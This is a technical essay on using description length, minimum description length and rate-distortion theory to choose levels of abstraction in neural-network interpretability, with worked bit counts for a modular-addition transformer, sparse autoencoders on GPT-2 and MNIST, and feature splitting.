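# Description length and compression as criteria for choosing a level of abstraction in interpretability

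## What is a level of description, and how is its length measured?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to get the activations of that layer's neurons. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every step, but a list of a few billion multiplications doesn't explain how the network works. We need units to explain the network, and a level of description is a choice of units, such as neurons, features, pieces of the weight matrices, or the steps of an algorithm.

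Some proposals choose a level of description by compression, preferring, among descriptions that match the network equally well, the one that takes the fewest bits to send. This is attractive because a count of bits would replace the researcher's taste. How far it does so depends on what researchers count and which code they use. This is easiest to see in a small network that researchers understand unusually well.

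### One network at four levels

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. It has a single layer, in which attention heads bring the two numbers together and 512 neurons process the result. It then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit. The network was trained on 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible sums. It first memorised those and failed on the rest, and started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

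At the level of neurons, a description of the trained network is a list of 512 functions of $a$ and $b$. The list has a lot of structure, since for 433 of the neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance.

At the level of features, the units are directions in activation space, each representing a property of the input. The ten directions that matter here correspond to the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for the five "key frequencies" $k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions of the neurons' activity, the network's loss (its error on the task) fell by half. Removing only those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing.

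One can also break the weights into simpler matrices. The matrix that maps neurons to logits has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries. It is nearly equal to the sum of ten rank-one matrices, each the product of a column of 113 numbers and a row of 512. The difference has less than 0.55% of the original matrix's norm. Writing down the ten columns and rows takes 6,250 numbers.

At the level of the algorithm, the network represents $a$ and $b$ as angles on a circle for each of five key frequencies, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$. The cosines for the five frequencies add up at the correct $c$ and largely cancel elsewhere.

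None of the four descriptions is wrong, but each leaves something out. The algorithm, for example, does not explain how a layer of neurons that can only add and clip produces products of sines. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier work had left the neuron layer as a black box, and explains that layer in a related family of networks, which add modulo 59 by a somewhat different algorithm (the "pizza" rather than the "clock"). In those networks, each neuron contributes one rectangle to a numerical approximation of an integral. Including that detail makes the description longer.

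There is also more than one candidate for the top level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the computation in two-layer networks as a majority vote among frequencies. The choice of units can also make a network look much more complicated than it is. Networks that *multiply* modulo a prime seemed to require all frequencies until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed one, again modulo 113, with the version of the Fourier transform that suits multiplication. In that basis the same weights are sparse, and the algorithm reduces multiplication to addition using discrete logarithms.

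*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies an older neuroscience sense of "level" to AI. David Marr distinguished what a system computes, which algorithm it uses, and what physical parts it runs on. For example, a cash register computes sums. It may use decimal digits with carrying, and it may be made of gears or silicon. In Marr's scheme, the neurons and the pieces of the weight matrix both belong to implementation, so his levels are coarser than the ones discussed here.

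### Why neurons often fail, and what a sparse autoencoder does

In the addition network, the neurons are passable units. In language models they often are not, and the usual explanation is superposition, an idea from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, and the interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are active on any one input. The features then cannot each have their own neuron, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

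A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into $D$ numbers $z_1,\dots,z_D$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, $\hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant offset. Each direction $d_i$ together with its activation $z_i$ is a latent, the whole set is the dictionary, and $D$ is the dictionary's width. In the standard form, training minimises

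$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The aim is to minimise L0, the average number of latents active on an input, but a count of nonzero entries has no useful gradient, so the loss uses the L1 penalty instead.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses an openly available SAE for one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The SAE replaces 768 activations with about 65 active latents out of 25,000 and recovers 93% of the variance. There are fewer numbers to send, but the sender must also specify which 65 of the 25,000 latents they belong to. Counting numbers therefore doesn't show whether the description is shorter, which is why the proposals count bits.

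### Bits, entropy and the two-part code

To pick out one of $N$ equally likely items takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so one of 113 answers costs 6.8. If some items are more common than others, a good code gives them shorter words: an item of probability $p$ gets about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The average over all items,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

is the entropy, and no uniquely decodable code has a shorter average length. Take a latent that is either on or off. If it is on for half of all inputs, its state costs one bit per input; if it is on for one input in a hundred, it costs 0.08 bits. Rarely active units are cheap to report, which is the link between sparsity and compression.

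Entropy assumes that sender and receiver already share the probabilities. In practice the sender has to transmit those too, or whatever other regularity the code exploits. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 on, puts both costs into one sum. In the version that Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents first, one chooses the model $M$ that minimises

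$$L(M) + L(\text{data} \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits it takes to send the model and $L(\text{data}\mid M)$ the number it takes to send the data to someone who already has the model. This is a two-part code. Grünwald's standard case is a curve through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to send, but then the sender must report a large error for every point. A polynomial that passes through all the points leaves no errors to report and costs a great deal itself. The sum is smallest somewhere in between.

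If the model assigns probabilities, there is one sensible code for the data, with length $-\log_2 P(\text{data}\mid M)$, but there is no such natural code for the model itself. As Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another, and later versions of MDL exist largely to avoid this problem. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a neural network must first fix the precision of the weights, and that this choice shifts the trade-off between the length of the model and the length of the data given the model.

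*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to explanations. The "data" are the network's behaviour, the "model" is the explanation, and the second term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network. Its worked example is a linear classifier that reads 64 input features and reports an animal and a colour. At 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or connecting wire in the diagram, the classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe as one undivided block and 1,744 bits when the diagram separates the animal path from the colour path. The divided description is shorter because the extra wiring takes fewer bits than the weights it saves. Gauderis and colleagues say that the constants matter less than which description is shorter, but at 75 bits or more per box or wire, the undivided block would be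 shorter.

### The sum, or the smallest size within a tolerance

One can either minimise the sum of the two terms, as above, or set a limit on acceptable error and look for the shortest description that stays within it. These two methods can select different levels.

The second way comes from rate-distortion theory. The rate is the number of bits in the description, and the distortion is the measured loss of fidelity when the description replaces the original. Distortion can be measured by squared error, for example, or by the KL divergence between the network's output probabilities and those of its replacement, which is the average number of extra bits needed when coding with the wrong distribution. The rate-distortion curve gives the smallest rate that achieves each distortion. Choosing a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable distortion, selects a point on that curve. Ayonrinde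 and colleagues define their criterion this way, as the shortest SAE description whose loss stays below $\varepsilon$.

Gauderis and colleagues also prefer the tolerance. Their reason is that MDL was developed for noisy measurements, where some of the misfit is noise that no model should reproduce. A trained network has no such noise, because its exact function is known. The analyst can therefore treat fidelity and size separately and decide how much fidelity to give up.

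The sum also depends on the number of inputs. It counts the model's length once, but the length of the corrections grows with every input, so MDL tends to select more complex models when there is more data, as Grünwald notes. The addition task has exactly 12,769 inputs, but a language model can be given any number, and it is unclear how many should count as "the data". Setting a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the average error avoids that problem, but the analyst is then free to choose both $\varepsilon$ and the distortion measure.

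The choice of error measure can matter as much as the size of the tolerance. Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits of their network with the five-frequency formula and recovered 95% of the variance. Measured by squared error, the formula is a slightly imperfect copy of the network, but its task loss is lower, at $4.7\times10^{-8}$ against the network's $2.4\times10^{-7}$. The formula would therefore meet a tolerance set on task loss, and the missing 5% of the variance would go undetected.

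### A rule with exceptions, counted in bits

The addition task is small enough to count completely. The bit counts that follow are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a network's full behavior on this task, which is its answer to each of the 12,769 sums. The most direct way is to send the answers in an agreed order. Each answer takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. Yip and colleagues treat the corresponding procedure, running the neuron layer on every possible input, as the null explanation, which provides no understanding of what happens inside.

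The sender can instead send a rule. A one-line program for addition modulo 113, say forty characters at eight bits each, takes 320 bits, provided the receiver already has the programming language. If the network always adds correctly, the program is enough. If the network gets some sums wrong, the sender also lists those exceptions. Each exception takes about 20.5 bits, with 13.6 to identify the sum among the 12,769 possible ones and 6.8 to give the network's answer.

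With 100 exceptions, the rule and the list of exceptions together take about 2,400 bits, and the table is about 37 times longer. With 5,000 exceptions, they take about 102,600 bits, which is more than the table. The table becomes the shorter description at roughly 4,240 exceptions, a third of all sums. The threshold is about a third because each exception requires three numbers modulo 113 (the two inputs and the answer), while each table entry requires only one.

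Listing addresses is an inefficient way to mark 5,000 exceptions. The sender could instead use one bit per sum, 0 if the rule holds and 1 if it doesn't, and then send only the values of the exceptions.

| Exceptions | Rule and address list | Rule and one-bit marks | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,400 bits | 13,800 bits | 87,100 bits |
| 5,000 | 102,600 bits | 47,200 bits | 87,100 bits |

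With the marks, the rule wins again at 5,000 exceptions, and by a wide margin. The network is the same in both columns.

The result also depends on how much error the analyst tolerates. If wrong predictions on 1% of sums are acceptable, the bare 320-bit rule is enough for the network with 100 exceptions. At a tolerance of 40%, it is also enough for the network with 5,000. Few people would accept that error rate in arithmetic, but the method of counting bits doesn't rule it out.

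Networks of this mixed kind are plausible. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) studies training on modular addition with some randomly corrupted labels, and a network that fitted all those labels would literally be a rule with exceptions. Nanda's network was similar before it generalised. It got the 3,831 training sums right, and if its other answers were no better than chance, about 8,900 of them were exceptions to the rule. With the address list, the shortest description of this network is the table before grokking and the rule afterwards.

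All of this measures only behaviour. A "clock" network and a "pizza" network that return the same 12,769 answers have the same table and the same rule, although they compute the answers differently. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the outputs to match, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. A criterion for choosing between neurons, features and weight components needs a distortion measure that includes the internal computation.

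### Privileged or merely convenient

Whether such a count picks out one level of description for a network, several, or none depends on what "pick out" means. Here, a level is privileged if the criterion selects it because of the network and its data, and still selects it when the code is changed in a reasonable way. With 100 exceptions, the addition rule passes this test against the table: it is 37 times shorter under one code and six times shorter under the other. With 5,000 exceptions it fails, because which description is shorter depends on the bookkeeping choice of how to mark the exceptions. A level that wins only under a particular code, tolerance or purpose is merely convenient, though it may still be the right one to work with.

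Researchers differ on whether to expect a privileged level of description. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a small language model into rank-one pieces, which they call parameter subcomponents. They argue that components with the right properties would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. He et al. hold that no single level gives the complete picture. Rissanen's philosophy, as Grünwald reports it, has no place for a true state of nature. It treats models as languages for describing regularities in data, and a shorter description as better but not as the true one. MDL alone therefore does not guarantee that a privileged level exists. Evidence for one would have to come from measuring description lengths for actual networks and finding a description that is much shorter than the others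 under many codes and over a broad range of tolerances. The measurements could also favour different levels at different tolerances, or description length could rise so smoothly with fidelity that no point on the curve stands out.

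## How many bits does a sparse dictionary cost?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations of one layer, so its description length is the number of bits needed to send those activations using the SAE. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' setup, a sender has an activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit), and a receiver must reconstruct each vector to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For each token, the sender runs the encoder and transmits the active latents. The sender also transmits the decoder once for the whole dataset, and the receiver uses it to turn the latents back into approximate activation vectors. The encoder adds no bits to the description length because the receiver never runs it.

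This is a two-part code in which the decoder is the model and the latents are the data, with a tolerance for error instead of a list of corrections.

The cost of one token has a simple upper estimate. For each active latent, the sender has to give an address (which of the $D$ dictionary entries it is) and a value (how active it is). An address takes $\log_2 D$ bits. If a value takes $B$ bits, then

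$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

An SAE with a lower $L_0$ has fewer active latents to report, but at a fixed error it usually needs a larger dictionary, which makes each latent's address longer. Minimising $L_0$ alone ignores address length and leads to an enormous dictionary with one active entry at a time. Minimising bits takes address length into account, so it should settle on a smaller dictionary with more active entries.

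### Each latent has to make sense on its own

The shortest message doesn't have to explain anything. If the receiver has a copy of GPT-2, the sender can just transmit the text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this takes at most 15.6 bits per token, and the receiver can recompute every activation exactly. Learned compressors can also make messages short. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) reports one that sends activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in 150 bits per token, against 12,288 bits uncompressed, without making the network's predictions worse. Deeper layers needed more bits. But such codes are designed to split a network across machines, and there is no reason to expect that a person could read them.

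Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore restrict which codes count. They require independent additivity: the explanation of a set of active latents should be roughly the sum of the explanations of the single latents,

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

For explanations in words, "sum" means something like stringing adjectives together, as in "big blue ball". The requirement is meant to let researchers interpret each latent without considering the others, whether they look at the inputs that activate it or change it and watch the output. Otherwise they would have to study combinations, and 25,000 latents already form about 312 million pairs.

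A linear decoder meets the requirement, unlike a general nonlinear one, because each active latent adds its own vector to the reconstruction regardless of which other latents are active. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow latents arranged in trees, because a person can read each tree as a unit. In a tree, a child latent such as "bird" can be active only if its parent, such as "animal", is active.

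Because the latents must make sense separately, the sender encodes each one separately, and the total number of bits is the sum of their individual entropies. A joint code could use fewer bits when two latents tend to be active together, but this count leaves out those savings. The exception is a tree of latents, where the sender doesn't have to encode a child while its parent is off.

Independent additivity doesn't guarantee that a decoder's units mean anything to a person. Ayonrinde and colleagues give raw neuron activations as their example of entangled quantities that nobody can interpret one by one. Yet when they count bits, they say that sending the raw activations satisfies independent additivity, presumably because the neurons' contributions to the activation vector add up. A lookup table that stores every activation vector also satisfies it, since only one entry is active at a time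 and has nothing to interact with. So the requirement excludes some unreadable decoders, and counting bits has to exclude the others.

### Choosing an SAE in five steps

The selection procedure that Ayonrinde and colleagues propose goes as follows.

1. Fix the tolerance $\varepsilon$. It can limit the reconstruction error, or the network's own prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations.
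2. Train a set of SAEs with different widths and sparsities that all stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' activations more and more coarsely until the error would exceed the tolerance. This gives the number of bits a value really needs.
4. For each latent $i$, count how often it takes each rounded value $\alpha$, and add up the entropies: $H = -\sum_{i,\alpha} p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha$.
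5. Pick the SAE with the smallest total.

The entropy in step 4 is usually well below the simple estimate $L_0(B+\log_2 D)$, partly because the estimate includes bits for the order of the active latents, although the order carries no information. With 65 active latents, this adds $\log_2(65!) \approx 302$ bits. The entropy is also lower because the latents that are active most often get shorter addresses.

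Step 2 takes the most compute because it requires training many SAEs and discarding all but one. This is practical for small images but much less so for a large language model. Ayonrinde and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest including the entropy directly in the training loss instead.

### GPT-2, with and without the same error

For language models, they give a worked example rather than an experiment. It uses the GPT-2 SAE from the previous section, with 65 of 25,000 latents active. That SAE belongs to layer 8 and is one of twelve for GPT-2 Small that Bloom (2024), in *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, released to the public. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume 7 bits per value, which is an 8-bit number without the sign, because a latent's activation is never negative. The description length is then

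$$65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits per token.}$$

About 950 of these bits, or two thirds, are addresses. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. By this count the SAE makes the description almost four times shorter.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed precision, since the SAE description is shorter for any $B$ above about 1.4 bits. The dense figure is also slightly too low, because activations can be negative and need a sign bit, which would bring it to 6,144 bits.

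A more serious problem is that the two descriptions are not equally accurate. The SAE loses about 7% of the variance, and Bloom measured a rise in GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.3 to 3.45 when the reconstructions replace the real activations. The dense description is supposed to lose nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason.

A rough calculation suggests that the comparison is more than slightly unfair, because the SAE's fourfold advantage nearly disappears once the dense vector is allowed the same 7% error. Rate-distortion theory gives the number of bits needed to send the dense vector with that error. In the worst case, all 768 activations vary independently and by the same amount, with a normal distribution. An ideal code then needs $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.9$ bits per activation, or about 1,470 bits per token. Real activations are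 correlated and vary by different amounts, so the true figure is lower, but how much lower would have to be measured.

Removing the wasted ordering also shortens the SAE's description, to about 1,100 bits if every latent is active equally often and to fewer if the frequencies are unequal. The SAE's description may still be the shorter one, but the published figures don't establish this, because they compare an approximate description with an exact one.

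The same gap appears in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), which applies the address-plus-value formula to messages that two models exchange as activation vectors. With 4,096 dictionary entries, each address takes 12 bits and each value takes 16. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't compare the SAE with ordinary rounding or low-rank compression at the same number of bits.

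### Why the dictionary must be in the count

Ayonrinde and colleagues also calculate the description length for the opposite extreme, a dictionary so large that every activation vector has its own entry. In this "one-hot" code, $L_0 = 1$ and a single address describes each token. They set $D$ to the number of possible sequences of 128 tokens, $50{,}257^{128}$, so an address is $128 \times 15.6 \approx 1{,}999$ bits long. They report a resulting description length of 13,993 bits per token.

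That number is wrong by the paper's own formula. It equals $B \times \log_2 D$, or 7 times 1,999, but the formula adds the two terms, which gives $1 \times (7 + 1{,}999) = 2{,}006$ bits. After the correction, the SAE is still the shortest of the three descriptions, but it is only 30% shorter than the one-hot code, compared with ten times shorter by the printed figures. The one-hot code also now takes fewer bits than the dense activations.

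The choice of $D$ is also odd. The paper describes a dictionary with a row for each activation in the dataset, but $50{,}257^{128}$ counts every possible 128-token sequence. Bloom trained the SAEs on 300 million tokens. A table with one row for each of those tokens needs only $\log_2(3\times10^8) \approx 28$ bits per address, and it needs no values because each row already holds the exact vector.

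So if we count only the bits sent with each token, a lookup table takes 28 bits and makes no error, while the SAE takes 1,405 bits and loses 7% of the variance. A plain list of every activation the layer produced would score better on this criterion than the SAE. In the addition task, the lookup table scored worse than the one-line rule because we also counted the bits needed to send the table itself.

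Counting the dictionary's bits has the same effect here. Each row holds 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at 7 bits per number, and the sender uses each row only once. The SAE's 25,000 rows take about 134 million bits in total, but the sender uses them to encode 300 million tokens.

| Description | Sent with each token | Dictionary, per token | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 25,000 entries | 1,405 bits | 0.4 bits | 1,405 bits |
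| Dense activations | 5,376 bits | none | 5,376 bits |
| Lookup table, 300 million entries | 28 bits | 5,376 bits | 5,404 bits |

When the dictionary is counted, the lookup table takes slightly more bits than sending the activations as they are, because it contains all of them plus the addresses.

Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but then leave it out, arguing that the sender transmits it only once and that its share becomes negligible for a large dataset. This is true for a dictionary of fixed size, as the 0.4 bits show, but not for one that grows with the data, as the lookup table does. Researchers who leave the dictionary out avoid selecting the table only because nobody trains an SAE that wide.

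### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

The experiment in the same paper tests the criterion on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs describe the images themselves rather than a network's activations, so people have some idea of what the parts should be.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. They looked for combinations of width and sparsity that reached the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. Rounding the nonzero values to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied between the SAEs. They then computed each SAE's description length.

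Narrow dictionaries with many active latents had long descriptions, and the length grew in proportion to $L_0$, which suggests that the values accounted for most of the bits. Their latents looked like small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. In the densest dictionaries, they began to resemble the smeared patterns that principal component analysis produces. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents also had long descriptions, but because of the addresses, and their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description fell between these extremes, and its latents looked like strokes, longer line segments that several digits share.

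This result is encouraging because the procedure makes no reference to strokes, yet a person who had to break handwritten digits into reusable parts might well choose them. It also shows that minimising bits and maximising sparsity can favour different solutions on a real dataset, since minimising $L_0$ would have led to the memorised digits.

The evidence is thin in other respects. The paper reports the minimum at only one error tolerance, and a larger tolerance might favor something other than strokes. The description of the latents as fragments, strokes or digits comes from looking at a sample of them, not from a rating study.

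Step 4 adds up only the entropies of the latents and leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each dictionary entry takes 3,920 bits at 5 bits per number. Averaged over the 60,000 training images, a dictionary of 1,000 entries adds about 65 bits per image, and one of 10,000 adds about 650. Unlike 0.4 bits out of 1,405, these amounts are too large to ignore. Including them would count further against the memorised digits, but it might also move the minimum towards narrower dictionaries and smaller parts.

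Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that as SAEs got wider, the number of dead latents, which don't activate on any input, began to rise at about the same width as the description length did. They did not test this systematically. If the pattern holds elsewhere, researchers could find the right width without computing any entropies.

### The bounce

The idea of using bits to find the right dictionary size predates this experiment. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of preliminary notes, Bricken, Batson and colleagues pointed out that researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and that dictionary learning required them to choose the number of features in advance. With too few, they would miss some, and with too many, they might split a real feature into parts. The note suggests solving both problems by defining features as the simplest factorization of the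 activations.

Factoring the matrix of activations gives $A = SD$, where $S$ contains the sparse codes and $D$ (here the dictionary, not its width) contains the directions. Bricken and colleagues counted the information in both matrices. For each matrix, they sorted the entries into a histogram with 100 bins, treated it as a probability distribution, and summed $-\log_2 p$ over all the entries. A larger dictionary takes more bits to describe $D$, but it can make $S$ sparser, which reduces the bits needed for $S$.

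They tried this on synthetic data whose true factors they knew. They generated sparse vectors and projected them at random into 32 dimensions, so the factors overlapped, much as features do in superposition. Then they ran a classical dictionary-learning algorithm with different dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and plotted the error against the total information. The curves "bounced" at the dictionary size that matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-off between error and information, and their directions were closest to the true ones.

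Bricken and colleagues wrote that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence for the existence of "real features". Ayonrinde and colleagues say they found a similar bounce, meaning the minimum in the MNIST experiment. That result is less informative than the synthetic one. The synthetic data had a true number of factors, and the bounce occurred at that number. For handwritten digits, nobody knows the true number, or whether there is one. Any dataset should also produce a minimum somewhere in the middle, because the values take many bits at one extreme and the addresses take many at the other. To count as evidence for real features, a minimum would have to be sharp, or agree with something researchers know independently.

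### Bit counts since 2025

The fullest recent count is for an image model. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, asked whether the units of a dictionary should be single directions at all. Their dictionaries consist of blocks of $b$ directions that switch on together. A block can represent something with internal variation, such as the orientation of a curve, and when $b = 1$ the dictionary reduces to a kind of SAE. They trained 288 dictionaries on the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and computed for each

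$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, ignoring their order. The second is the number needed to encode the coordinates inside the active blocks. The third is the number needed to encode the residual $r$, the part of the activation that the dictionary missed, precisely enough to reduce the error to $\delta$. The last is the number needed to describe the dictionary itself, divided by the number of tokens $N$ (or image patches, for an image model).

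This fixes two weaknesses of the earlier count. It includes the bits for the dictionary, so a lookup table can't score best. It also counts the bits for the residual, so researchers can compare dictionaries with different errors without first training them all to the same error.

Fel and colleagues justified their choice of tolerance by degrading DINOv3's activations step by step and checking when performance suffered. Image classification and segmentation worked about as well as before until roughly 20% of the variance was removed. Depth estimation was more sensitive, and only about 10% could be removed before its accuracy fell below 95% of the original. A tolerance can therefore be chosen by experiment, though it depends on the task.

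Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mostly on addresses, which specify what is active. In a dictionary of 16,384 blocks with three directions each, specifying which 32 blocks are active takes about 330 bits. An SAE with the same 49,152 directions, 96 of them active, needs about 998 bits. The disadvantage of blocks is that the sender must transmit all three coordinates of an active block, even if one would have been enough.

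At the 20% tolerance, the main variety of block dictionary gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions, at every width and sparsity. For another variety, the best size was one, two or three, so single directions did at least as well as larger blocks in some settings. Description length also changed little near the best block size. Fel and colleagues therefore trust the finding that small blocks beat single directions, but not any particular block size. A separate measurement supports their view, since blocks with 16 directions available used only about three on average.

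Work on language models has moved towards rate-distortion theory without counting bits. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) defines the rate as $L_0$ and assumes that sender and receiver already share the SAE, so the dictionary adds nothing to the rate. Under these assumptions, a lookup table would have a rate of one and no error. The paper avoids this case by considering SAEs with fewer latents than concepts.

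Their main result is that an SAE trained to be sparse will merge two concepts that often occur together, because one latent for the pair adds one unit to the rate, while two separate latents add two. The merged latents are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept. Requiring one concept per latent can never improve the best achievable combination of rate and error, and it often makes it worse. The detailed results assume idealised data in which concepts are perpendicular directions that are either on or off. But the general point also holds when description length is measured in bits, since adding a requirement to a minimisation can't lower the minimum. If researchers want single-concept latents, they may have to accept a longer description.

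Mencattini and colleagues then compared pairs of real SAEs for Google's open Gemma models. In each pair, one SAE was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other, and better in at least one respect. They reasoned that if making each latent represent a single concept means giving up some sparsity or accuracy, the better SAE should score as less interpretable. On the most expensive measure, in which a language model judges the latents, the better SAE instead scored as more interpretable in 89% of the pairs for one type of SAE. They conclude that the measure is unreliable. But their theorem is about the best possible SAE within a given budget, and a trained SAE can be worse than another in every respect.

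None of these works plots bits against dictionary width for a language-model SAE at a fixed error, which is needed to look for the bounce. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless claims that moving from sparsity to description length solves three problems for SAEs: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of width, and the uniqueness of the explanation. It leaves open whether the latents are causally relevant to what the network does. The claim about feature splitting rests on a calculation with two features. The direct evidence on width is the MNIST experiment, which used a single tolerance. The explanation is unique only among the SAEs that someone has trained, and only if no two of them have nearly equal description lengths.

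## Does counting bits settle how finely features should be split?

A small dictionary for a language model might have one latent for punctuation marks. A larger dictionary for the same activations often has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Because of this feature splitting, choosing a dictionary's size also means choosing how fine the description should be.

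Some splits are informative. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite a latent for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) that became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits, and one for encoded plain text. Other splits seem pointless, such as the dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts that Ayonrinde and colleagues mention. A good criterion would accept the first kind of split and reject the second. Sparsity can't distinguish them, because splitting always makes a description sparser. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that description length can, and show how with a two-feature model.

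### Two features, two or three latents

Suppose the activations contain two features, A and B, each either present or absent. A adds the vector $v_A$ when present, and B adds $v_B$. An unsplit dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both are active when both features are present. A split dictionary has three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "A and B together", and the last has the direction $v_A+v_B$. At most one of the three is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

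If A occurs with probability $p_A$, B with probability $p_B$, and both together with probability $p_{AB}$, then

$$L_0^{\text{unsplit}} = p_A+p_B, \qquad L_0^{\text{split}} = p_A+p_B-p_{AB}.$$

The split dictionary is sparser if the features ever occur together. The L1 penalty used in training also favors it. If the two vectors have length one and are perpendicular, two separate latents have a total activation of 2 when both features are present, while the split dictionary's combined latent needs only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The number of latents available limits splitting, so a wider dictionary splits more.

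In bits, a latent that is on for a fraction $p$ of inputs costs its entropy, $H(p)$, per input. The two description lengths are

$$DL^{\text{unsplit}} = H(p_A)+H(p_B),$$
$$DL^{\text{split}} = H(p_A-p_{AB})+H(p_B-p_{AB})+H(p_{AB}).$$

If two features are each active on 10% of inputs and are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs. The two latents then take $2\times0.469 = 0.938$ bits, and the three exclusive latents take slightly more, $2\times0.4365+0.0808 = 0.954$ bits. If the features instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the two latents still take 0.938 bits, because each is on as often as before, but the three exclusive latents take only 0.685. At these frequencies, splitting takes fewer bits once the features occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times as often as they would by chance.

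This rule is sensible. A latent for the pair is worth having if A and B nearly always occur together, because two separate latents would then encode the same event twice, but not if they coincide only by chance.

The rule is less robust than it looks. It leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, and in a layer the size of GPT-2's, a third entry takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits per number. Splitting saves 0.253 bits per input in the correlated case, so it offsets the extra entry only after about 21,000 inputs. The rule also assumes that features are simply on or off. If each active latent also needed a 7-bit value, splitting two independent features would save 0.07 bits of values per input, more than the 0.016 bits it adds. This works only if the two features' strengths rise and fall together, because otherwise a single value can't describe both and the reconstruction gets worse.

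### Both dictionaries carry the same information

The argument also has a more basic limit. Each input has neither feature, only A, only B, or both, and the two latents identify which case holds exactly, as do the three exclusive latents. If the sender encodes the case with an ideal joint code, the description length is therefore the same for both dictionaries.

| A and B occur together | Two latents, coded separately | Three latents, coded separately | Either dictionary, joint code |
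|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits | 0.938 bits |
| 8% of inputs | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits | 0.680 bits |

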